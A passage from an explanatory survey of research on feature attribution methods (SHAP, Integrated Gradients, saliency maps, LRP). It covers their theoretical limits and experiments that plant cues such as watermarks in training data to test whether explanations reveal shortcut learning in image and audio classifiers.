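Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result. Suppose someone knows the scores at an input x and wants to know what happens when x_j moves by up to δ in either direction while the other features stay fixed. They have two hypotheses, for example that the output stays the same and that it rises with x_j. A test is any rule that chooses between the hypotheses using only the scores, perhaps with the help of a coin. Its specificity is the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it accepts the second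 when that is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A person who ignores the scores and picks the second hypothesis with probability τ gets a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem says that for any test based on a complete and linear method,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no such test comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

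The theorem has two assumptions. First, the baseline must include at least one value of x_j more than δ away from its current value, which a single training example can provide. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that match either hypothesis near x and vary freely farther away. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second assumption, but linear models don't.

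The proof extends the one-variable case. If a function depends only on x_j and is flat near x, bending it up or down further away changes its average over the baseline. By completeness, this changes the score of x_j, but the function stays flat near x. The right bend can give x_j any score, such as 0.3. Another function that depends only on x_j but rises near x can be bent elsewhere until x_j also scores 0.3. By linearity, all the other features score 0 in both cases. The two functions have identical scores, so a test that uses these scores and picks the second hypothesis with probability p for one function must do so for the other.

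This argument doesn't apply to the gradient, which depends only on how the function behaves near the input. The gradient reliably distinguishes models that respond to a feature from models that hardly do, but only for small enough changes to that feature.

This is a worst-case theorem, like the hardness results for finding small sets of pixels. It shows that a score alone doesn't justify a conclusion about a network, but the networks people train might seldom have such awkward bends. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed scores at 20 test inputs. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether raising it gave a higher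 output than lowering it, and whether the output varied unusually much. They checked how well the scores predicted both.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient and two related methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better, though not reliably. On images, every method was close to guessing, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each feature was a single pixel. People usually read a saliency map to learn which regions matter, and a method could find the right region even if it were useless for single pixels.

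### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that one can answer such questions without any scores, by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in x_j, and one wants to detect any effect of size ε or more within a distance δ. Running the model at n random values of x_j never gives a false alarm, and detects a real effect with probability of at least

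1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92%. Ten features that may matter only in combination, such as ten pixels of a watermark, require about 20,000 runs. That is still practical for many models, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. The user must also choose which features to test.

Scores are more useful when the user already knows that the model is simple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation at x informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs at other inputs that the output at x alone would allow. SHAP scores are informative if the model is known to be a decision tree of limited depth, but not if it could be any decision tree. Gradients are informative if the function's slope can't change too fast. They become uninformative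 if the function could be a straight line with tiny wiggles, because a wiggle can have any slope while hardly affecting the outputs. Günther and colleagues conclude that the problem is less the particular methods than trying to describe an arbitrarily complex function with a few numbers at one point. This fits the better results on tabular data, where Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned fairly simple functions.

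### High scores for irrelevant features

The example with Φ also shows that an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score. At (1, 1, 1), x3 is irrelevant in the logical sense introduced earlier, since it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output, but it scores −5/24. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. The tree has four binary features and outputs 1 only if x1 = 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Changing x1 alone leaves it at 0, while changing any one of the other features makes it 1. But the Shapley value of x1 is 0.17, and the others have −0.12 each.

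This happens because Shapley values also depend on the tree's outputs at inputs very different from the one being explained. When no feature is fixed, the tree outputs 1 for 3/16 of inputs. Fixing x1 at 0 doubles this to 3/8, because the tree can output 1 only when x1 is 0. So x1 gets a large positive score for making an output of 1 more likely, even though the output here is 0.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even smaller example, a model with two binary features. If x1 = 1, the model outputs 1 whatever x2 is. If x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 when x2 = 0 and 3/2 when x2 = 1. At the input (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output. The average output is 3/4, so fixing x1 first raises the average by 1/4, to 1. Fixing x2 first raises the average to 5/4, and then fixing x1 lowers it by 1/4. The two changes from fixing x1 cancel,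 so x1 gets a score of 0, while x2 gets 1/4. The same paper describes similar failures in models with continuous inputs and outputs.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features and found that in 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value for at least one input. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.90% an irrelevant feature has the largest value for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs and is counted if the problem occurs for any of them, so these percentages overstate how often it occurs for a typical input. Across all inputs to all the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of cases and ranks first in about 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that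 examples also exist for any larger number of features, but doesn't establish how often they arise in trained networks.

x1 gets a nonzero Shapley value in the tree because the model does depend on it. At (0, 0, 0, 1), changing x1 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. The score misleads only people who read it as explaining what produced the output at (0, 0, 0, 0), but people usually read a score for a single input that way.

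The software adds its own errors. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP tool's estimates with exact Shapley values on models small enough for exact computation. The two sets of values almost never ranked the features in the same order.

### Repairs and defences

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) traces the problem to the choice of v(S), not to Shapley's way of averaging. One repair is to let v(S) be 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always scores 0. In the four-feature tree, x1 gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. In the two-feature example, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0.

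This approach requires checking whether a set of features guarantees the output, which is hard for neural networks. A tool called nuSHAP avoids this difficulty by checking only a sample of inputs, so the guarantee holds only for that sample. In their 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues compared its five highest-ranked features with SHAP's, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same order). The average was as high as 0.84 on a small dataset about irises, but 0 on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, which is too strong for the iris data. The two tools also measure different things, so disagreement between them doesn't show that SHAP has failed at its own task.

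Létoffé and colleagues also quote the defence that researchers have used SHAP extensively and that it has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. They reply that popularity is no substitute for rigour and that the main conclusions of such studies need reassessment. The defence has some force if SHAP only suggested a hypothesis that researchers then confirmed by experiment, but little if the score itself was the evidence.

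Researchers often average the absolute SHAP scores of a feature across a dataset and discard the feature if the result is near zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can discard a feature the model depends on. They construct a function of two features for data that lie on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, but that feature's score is exactly 0 everywhere on the ring. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values from outside the ring, and they chose the outputs there so that the terms in the score cancel.

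Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the rows include combinations that never occurred together. If a feature's score is zero at every possible combination, the function doesn't depend on that feature on those combinations, and if the average score is small, removing the feature has little effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a version of this for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating the scores. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which is about the scores at a single input. In the two-feature example, x1 scores 0 at (1, 1) but 1/2 at (1, 0), so checking every combination reveals the dependence.

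### Features that carry the same information

So far, v(S) has filled in the features outside S without regard to the ones inside it. This is the interventional version of SHAP. The conditional version draws the missing features only from cases that match x on the features in S. The difference matters when features are correlated. Suppose x1 = x2 in all the data, their average is 0, and the model outputs x1. At an input where both are 1, the interventional version gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. The conditional version gives each a score of 1/2, even though the model doesn't use x2, because knowing either feature is enough to know the output.

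Researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the choice between the conditional and interventional versions as a dilemma, because the first requires another model of how the features are related and the second runs the model on combinations of features unlike anything in the data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, but Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one in risk management because strange combinations can produce implausibly large scores.

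*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right attribution score depends on the application, and compares credit risk with biological discovery. A loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model uses the numbers, so the score should be true to the model. A biologist studying gene expression in a blood cancer uses the model only to find the relevant genes. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recounts that the conditional version of the score identified more of the true underlying variables in the biological case.

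Correlation also limits what any ranking can achieve when designers retrain a model. One run may produce a model that uses only x1, and the next a model that uses only x2, so a ranking that stays the same between runs is wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking includes all the features, not that the scores add up to a particular total.

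### What should "important" mean?

Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature's importance depends on the data as well as the model. A feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the right answer, a requirement they call the statistical association property. Suppressors, which a good model uses only to remove noise from other features, should therefore score 0. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP fail this requirement. The conditional version of SHAP fails because a suppressor still improves the prediction once the noisy feature is known.

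Haufe and colleagues start from what people want explanations for. A radiologist who sees a high score on tissue that has nothing to do with cancer may dismiss a model that is working correctly. A scientist may mistake a suppressor for a cause of disease. A patient may learn of a change that would alter the model's output without improving the illness, such as treating a symptom but not its cause. Haufe and colleagues also object to the common practice of checking scores by deleting the highest-scoring features and seeing whether accuracy drops. Deleting a suppressor lowers accuracy, so methods that give suppressors high scores do better on this check.

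Some methods do better by this standard. The Pattern approach relates the output of a linear model to each feature separately, so a suppressor gets no credit in the simple examples, and later versions extend the idea to nonlinear models. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also aims to keep suppressors from getting credit. It modifies Shapley values using information about which variables cause which, but this information is often unavailable.

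The requirement means that both signals must score 0 in the earlier example, where the answer is 1 exactly when two binary signals differ, even though the answer depends on nothing else. Such pairs might occur in one of the uses that Haufe and colleagues discuss, which is finding diseases that depend on a complex interaction between genes.

The table compares the definitions on examples from this section and earlier ones, assuming that each model gives the right answers.

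| Feature | Can the output depend on it? | Does changing it alone change this output? | Is it informative by itself? | Interventional SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 as a suppressor, in x1 − x2 | Yes | Yes | No | Usually not 0 |
| x1 in the four-feature tree, at (0, 0, 0, 0) | Yes | No | Yes | 0.17 |
| x1 in the two-feature model, at (1, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| x2 as an unused copy of x1 | No | No | Yes | 0 |
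| One of two signals that must differ | Yes | Yes | No | Not 0 |

Developers who want to remove unused features need to know which features the model depends on, as does anyone predicting how it will behave when one feature changes independently of the rest. In the suppressor example, a fault in the instrument that measures x2 would corrupt the output, even though x2 isn't associated with the answer. A scientist looking for variables related to a disease should measure association instead, but that can't show whether a particular model uses those variables.

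Someone who suspects that an X-ray classifier uses a hospital's markings as a shortcut needs evidence that the classifier depends on the markings and that the markings are associated with the diagnosis. They also have to check whether that association fails in X-rays from other hospitals.

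## Experiments with cues planted in the training data

In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues published *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, which helped persuade researchers that saliency maps can reveal shortcuts. They used an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to examine a model that sorted photographs into classes such as horse and car. LRP works backwards from the model's output, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. On some pictures of horses, the pixels with the largest shares lay on a photographer's watermark in the corner. The watermark was far more common on pictures of horses than on other pictures, so it predicted the class.

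Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that this story combines two observations. The map highlighted the watermark, and the watermark was associated with horses. A comparison with a model that never learned to use the watermark is needed before concluding, as many readers did, that maps of this kind show what a model has learned. The map might have highlighted the watermark for that model too.

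Experimenters plant a cue by adding an artificial feature, such as a printed tag, to the training images of one class, and then train a model on them. They confirm that the model uses the cue by adding it to new images and watching the answers change, or by counting errors on data where the cue no longer goes with the class. They also train a second model that has no reason to use the cue. Then they apply an explanation method to both models and check whether it would reveal the difference to someone who didn't know about the cue.

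### Cues that the user does not know about

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that the model relies on a hospital's tag.

They trained models to judge bone development from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis in knees, and to tell ten breeds of dog apart. In each case they gave one class a cue, which was a tag, a pattern of stripes or a slightly blurred background. To confirm that a model used its cue, they took images that it had not assigned to that class, added the cue, and counted how many it now assigned there. They called a model reliant if more than 85% moved and normal if fewer than 10% did. They then tested three families of explanation methods:

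- Attribution methods score each pixel. Adebayo and colleagues used the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.
- Concept activation requires the user to collect images that show some concept, such as a tag. The method finds a direction in the network's activations that separates these images from others, then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score of a class.
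- Training-point ranking estimates how much each training example affected the model's loss on a particular test image.

They compared each map from the attribution methods with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. Their measure of visual similarity is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treat values from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and values above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for images with a tag.

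| Method | Hands, reliant model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, reliant model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An engineer who suspected the tag would find it highlighted in the model that relied on it, but would find it highlighted about as strongly in a model that ignored it. On the dog images, the normal model's gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than the reliant model's did. When the cue was a blurred background, even the reliant models' maps had similarities of only 0.13 to 0.35, so the methods missed the cue.

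An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' maps on such images. The maps were fairly similar for Guided Backpropagation (0.64 to 0.75) and less similar for the other methods (0.32 to 0.42). The researchers conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer. The lower figures are hard to interpret, because two normal models trained from different random seeds might also produce different maps, but a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag regardless of these figures.

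Concept activation revealed the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the attribution methods. It did not reveal the blur, even when the user tested for it. When the user tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the results did not differ significantly between models that relied on a planted cue and normal models. Adebayo and colleagues also tried an automated variant, which cuts images into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

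Training-point ranking revealed that a model relied on the cue if the user chose a test image that carried it. The highest-ranked training images then included more images with the cue than they did for a model that didn't rely on it. But a common check on such rankings is whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image, and models that relied on the cue did better on this check. A user could therefore become more confident in the faulty model.

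Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Those who had not been told about possible cues gave the model that relied on a planted cue a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanation methods. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Training-point ranking also lowered the normal model's rating to 3, so some of this caution was unrelated to the fault. Among participants who had been told about possible cues, the median rating for the model that relied on the cue was 2 with concept activation, 3 or higher with the other two methods, and 4 without an explanation.

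### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human user with a classifier and reached a more favourable conclusion. The classifier receives an explanation, such as a saliency map, and predicts whether the model behind it relies on a planted cue. The explanation method's score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

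The images showed simple computer-generated shapes from two collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and faint noise over the whole image. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on the cue and 100 normal ones, all from different starting parameters. The classifier was trained on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested on the remaining 30.

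| Explanation method | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Training-point ranking | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All the methods beat guessing. On 3dshapes, the classifier could nearly always identify a model that relied on the cue from a single map, even if the image lacked the cue and came from a class that had never appeared with it. People looking at those maps see nothing suspicious. The planted cue had apparently changed how the models treated unrelated images, in a way the classifier could detect from the maps.

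Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used. In their simple test, an ideal map scored 1.00 on this measure and a map of pure noise scored 0.97, while the classifier's accuracy was 0.82 with the ideal map and 0.51 with the noise. A high similarity score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a map is good.

However, the classifier had learned from 140 models labeled by whether they relied on the cue. An engineer who has one finished model and doesn't suspect a particular cue has no such collection, and couldn't build one without knowing which cue to plant. So the experiment shows that explanations contain information about the cue, but not that anyone could extract it without already knowing the cue. This is compatible with the poor results of the human participants, who saw only a few explanations and had no such training.

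### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In 2026, Clark and colleagues ran the comparison missing from the horse example. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped distinguish dogs from cats. In the second, it appeared on 50% of each, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five sets of starting parameters.

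They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect performance gives 1.

| Watermarks in training | Tested on 80% and 20% | Tested on 50% and 50% | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
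| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had learned the shortcut. They did best where the watermark still indicated dogs, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 where it did not. The networks in the middle row did equally well on all three kinds of test data.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five attribution methods. These included Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP, and two versions of LRP. For each map they calculated

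relative importance = (average score of the watermark's pixels) / (average score of all pixels)

taking absolute values of the scores. A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels are no more important than the rest.

The ratio was around 2 in all three groups when the test image had a watermark, and around 1 when it did not. Even the networks trained without watermarks produced maps that highlighted them. If the maps showed what the networks had learned, the ratio should have been high mainly for the networks that used the shortcut. Across the three groups, the presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²), depending on the method. Among the networks trained with watermarks, whether those watermarks were informative accounted for only 2% to 3%.

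Whether a network's training data contained any watermarks mattered more, accounting for up to 33% of the variation in some comparisons. But the ratio was highest for networks trained without watermarks, so a user looking for shortcuts would have suspected the wrong networks.

The maps also failed on images without a watermark. When the watermarks were informative, a missing watermark suggested a cat just as a watermark suggested a dog. The watermark always appeared in the same place, so a map that reflected this cue would have highlighted that spot even when it was empty. None of the methods assigned the empty spot noticeably more importance than the average pixel.

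### Brightness and edges

The maps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, a simple formula that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Clark and colleagues suggest that the maps mostly reflect salience, or how much something stands out in the image. To test this, they reversed the brightness encoding, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures stayed the same, and networks trained on the reversed numbers performed just as well. But SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area had without it, as did Integrated Gradients for networks whose training images included watermarks.

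The formula for Integrated Gradients may be part of the reason. It multiplies by the difference between a pixel's value and the baseline, so with a baseline of zero, pixels with values near zero get scores near zero, almost regardless of how the model uses them. Those pixels are black in the usual encoding and white, like the watermark, in the reversed one. The other version of LRP and an older method called Deconvolution still highlighted the watermark, so their scores probably depend more on edges.

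A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with overall lightness as the cue. Clark and colleagues darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. The AUROC of networks trained on these images fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Four of the five methods gave lightness a larger share of the importance in brighter images and a smaller share in darker ones, whether or not the network had learned to use it. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and lightened images, but only for networks that had learned to use it, which is what a user would want.

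Clark and colleagues tested only one common type of network and used each method's default settings. They also took the absolute values of the scores, which discarded the difference between scores that favour "dog" and scores that favour "cat". That difference might have helped to identify the networks that treated the watermark as a sign of a dog. Their ratio reduces each map to one number, whereas the classifier of Cardozo and colleagues could use the whole map, so the maps may contain more information about training than the ratio does.

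A map that highlights a watermark is also not necessarily wrong, because a network can depend on watermarks even if its training images had none. For the networks trained without watermarks, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one, so the watermarks must have changed some of their outputs. A network trained on uninformative watermarks may also use the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the fur underneath. Neither kind of dependence is a shortcut, but the maps did not distinguish them from shortcuts.

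### What remains of the discovery about horses

The 2019 model probably did rely on the watermark. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the watermark, the model no longer recognised a horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the model answered "horse". These results are good evidence of dependence even without the map.

The experiment with cats and dogs undermines the more general conclusion that the map revealed what the model had learned, because a similar map might have appeared for a model that had learned nothing about watermarks. The map still drew attention to something worth testing. The most conspicuous object in the corner happened to be a shortcut, but people could easily miss a shortcut that doesn't stand out.

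Clark and colleagues suspect that the same coincidence has made other applications look successful. Brain lesions often stand out in scans, and cancerous cells often stand out in tissue samples, so a map may highlight them because of their contrast even if the model relies on something else. Tests that insert artificial lesions into medical images may make attribution methods look better than they are for the same reason.

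### Searching the training images instead

A map of a test image can't highlight a cue that the image doesn't contain, so Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, draw maps over the training images. They first measure how much a small adjustment to the model that lowers its loss on a training image would also lower its loss on the test image. This identifies the training images that most influenced the model's answer. For each pixel in those images, they then compute how much a slight change to the pixel would change the image's influence.

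To check the method, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 20% of pixels in an influential training image, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the model for one more step on the result. Over 1,000 pairs of training and test images, this lowered the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average. Keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08, so the scores identify pixels that matter for learning.

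In one experiment, researchers added a red square to the corner of training images of sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, an ordinary saliency map mainly highlighted the sheep, which gave no hint of what had gone wrong. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the researchers' new maps highlighted the squares in those images.

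A red square is as conspicuous as a watermark, so in this example alone, the method may have highlighted it only because it stands out. Bacha and George partly address this objection. When they increased the share of training images with the square, accuracy on sheep without it fell and the square's scores rose. The square looked the same throughout, so its conspicuousness can't explain the rise. A stronger test would add the square to equal numbers of sheep and cow images and check that the method no longer highlights it.

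### Sounds that occur together

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used sounds that already occur together in real recordings, whereas the cues in the experiments above were added artificially. To make laughter a cue for applause, for example, they chose training clips of applause that also contained laughter. They did the same for dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. For comparison, they trained models on clips without the accompanying sound.

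Their method describes in words the sounds a model depends on. It silences short pieces of a clip to find which ones affect the model's answer and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, then describe what remains. A language model extracts five recurring concepts for the class from each audio-language model's descriptions of 30 clips. The method keeps only the concepts extracted for at least three of the six.

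The models learned four of the five planted shortcuts. The model for liquids had an average recall (the share of clips it recognised correctly, averaged over liquids and everything else) of 0.85 when the clips of liquids included female speech and 0.58 when they didn't. The models for applause, birds and cars had smaller but significant drops, and the model for dogs had none. The method identified laughter, male speech and speaking for three of the four learned shortcuts. For birds it produced only "continuous sound", which might lead a person who listens to the clips to think of wind. It did not identify a clock for dogs, the shortcut the model had not learned, or any of the accompanying sounds for the comparison models.

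This is the most encouraging result of these experiments, because the method produced the cue without anyone suggesting it. But the clips that Bolaños and colleagues explained for the comparison models seem to have contained no laughter or speech, so the method could hardly have listed either. It might list laughter only because laughter is prominent in the clips, just as saliency maps highlight watermarks. The dogs and clocks are the only check on this, and a ticking clock may be less prominent than a voice. Running the comparison models on the same clips would show whether this is so. The method also produced odd concepts, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a dog, so someone still has to review the list and test the plausible items.

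### Finding a cue by sorting maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues also proposed a way to search for shortcuts without examining maps one by one. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), computes maps for many images and groups similar maps. Each group should correspond to a different strategy the model uses. For example, one group might contain horses the model recognised by their shape, and another those it recognised by the watermark.

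*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on cues of varying complexity. Most of the experiments used only 1,000 images, to imitate the scarcity of medical data. In the versions summarised below, the cue had one value in 98% of the images in one class and the other value in 98% of the images in the other, so only ten images in each class broke the pattern.

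It was hard to tell from the ordinary accuracy scores that a network depended on the planted cue. In the simplest task, the network judged whether a small red square was dark or bright, and the cue was the brightness of the background. The network got 97.5% right on validation data with the same pattern as the training data, but only 51% on data where the background did not help predict the answer. The table gives average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue, before and after a correction method described below.

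| Task and planted cue | Accuracy before | Did SpRAy find the cue? | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51% | Yes, almost perfectly | 95% |
| Smiling; how opaque a watermark is | 51% | Poorly for the rare combinations | 80% |
| Cancer in tissue; colouring from two hospitals | 55% | In one class only | 79% |
| Blond hair; gender | 73% | No | 79% |

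In the smiling task, SpRAy flagged 30 unsmiling faces as having an opaque watermark, but only 20% of them did. Delzer and Bender had expected better because the original demonstration of SpRAy featured a watermark. Their watermark appeared in every image and varied only in opacity, and images with the rare combinations of expression and opacity may have been too few to form a recognisable group.

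Even the successes depended on knowing which cue had been planted. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then drew the groups by hand from plots. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have done the same. However, SpRAy also grouped some images by features that nobody had planted, including a black bar across a few tissue images and the background colour of the portraits. Both may have become associated with the answer by chance when the researchers selected their small samples. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks depended on either feature.

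The correction method in the table, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, doesn't require anyone to name the cue beforehand. It edits an image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't changed, the edit must have altered something irrelevant, and the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. In these experiments the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. An expert could only do this if the edited images were clear enough to judge. The method achieved the highest average accuracy in six of nine experiments, but in one of the others it brought no improvement. Bender helped to develop it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

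### How much planted cues can tell us

Planting a cue lets researchers count both misses and false alarms. When a map of an ordinary model highlights a hospital's tag, nobody can tell from the map whether it is right. Adebayo and colleagues and Clark and colleagues had to train a second model, with no reason to use the tag, to discover that the two models' maps look much the same.

The experimenters know one feature that such a model uses, but it may also use others, such as the shape of a dog's ears or the black bar in the tissue images. A map that highlights something other than the cue is therefore not necessarily wrong. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the information in the animals themselves.

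Planted cues also tend to be simpler than natural ones. A tag or a red square is small, always looks the same and often appears in the same place, and experimenters usually tie it closely to the answer so that the model learns it. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, more complex cues were harder to detect. The network also relied less on gender, the more complex cue, than on background brightness, so a complex cue may do less damage but be harder to find.

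This makes failures more informative than successes. A method that can't reveal a planted blur to someone who isn't looking for it is unlikely to reveal a subtler pattern in real X-rays, but a method that finds a red square may still miss a natural cue. The false alarms are harder to generalise from because they involved conspicuous objects, and a method that wrongly highlights a watermark might not highlight an inconspicuous feature.

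The audio experiment is somewhat less artificial because it selects real recordings, and Delzer and Bender included one dataset with a natural cue, in which the size of an ovarian follicle predicts its stage of growth. SpRAy recovered that cue only moderately well. But in all these experiments, somebody could describe the cue before training began. Experimenters can't plant a feature they can't describe, so this design offers little direct evidence about whether a method would find such a feature.

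## Experiments that alter the inputs of ordinarily trained models

When nobody has planted a cue, researchers don't know which features could have helped a model in training. They can still change one aspect of its inputs and see whether its outputs change, as Pfungst did with Hans. But most edits to a photograph or a sentence change more than one feature, and different edits have led researchers to opposite conclusions about the same kind of network.

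### Cats with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) that classify images rely on shape or on texture, such as fur or skin. Many researchers had believed that these networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts such as wheels and parts into objects such as cars. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. But networks often do badly on pictures unlike their training photographs, so this result didn't show that the missing texture was the cause.

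The researchers made images in which shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a cat repainted with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. The researchers made 1,280 such images from 16 categories of object, using only source pictures that all four networks in the experiment had classified correctly. They counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, ResNet-50 in 22.1%, and the other three networks in 17.2% to 42.9%.

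The training data seem largely responsible for the reliance on texture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object, 81% of the counted answers matched the shape. They also tested a network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the right answer for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. Ordinary training therefore does little to make a network learn an object's overall shape.

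This experiment became the standard evidence that image classifiers are biased towards texture. However, it only measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture indicate different classes. In an ordinary photograph they indicate the same class, and a network may depend on both.

The images also favoured texture, regardless of the network. Style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that turned the backgrounds white and gradually restored them. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount restored. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the repainted textures contain colours and pieces of contour from the source picture. Participants in the original experiment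 answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

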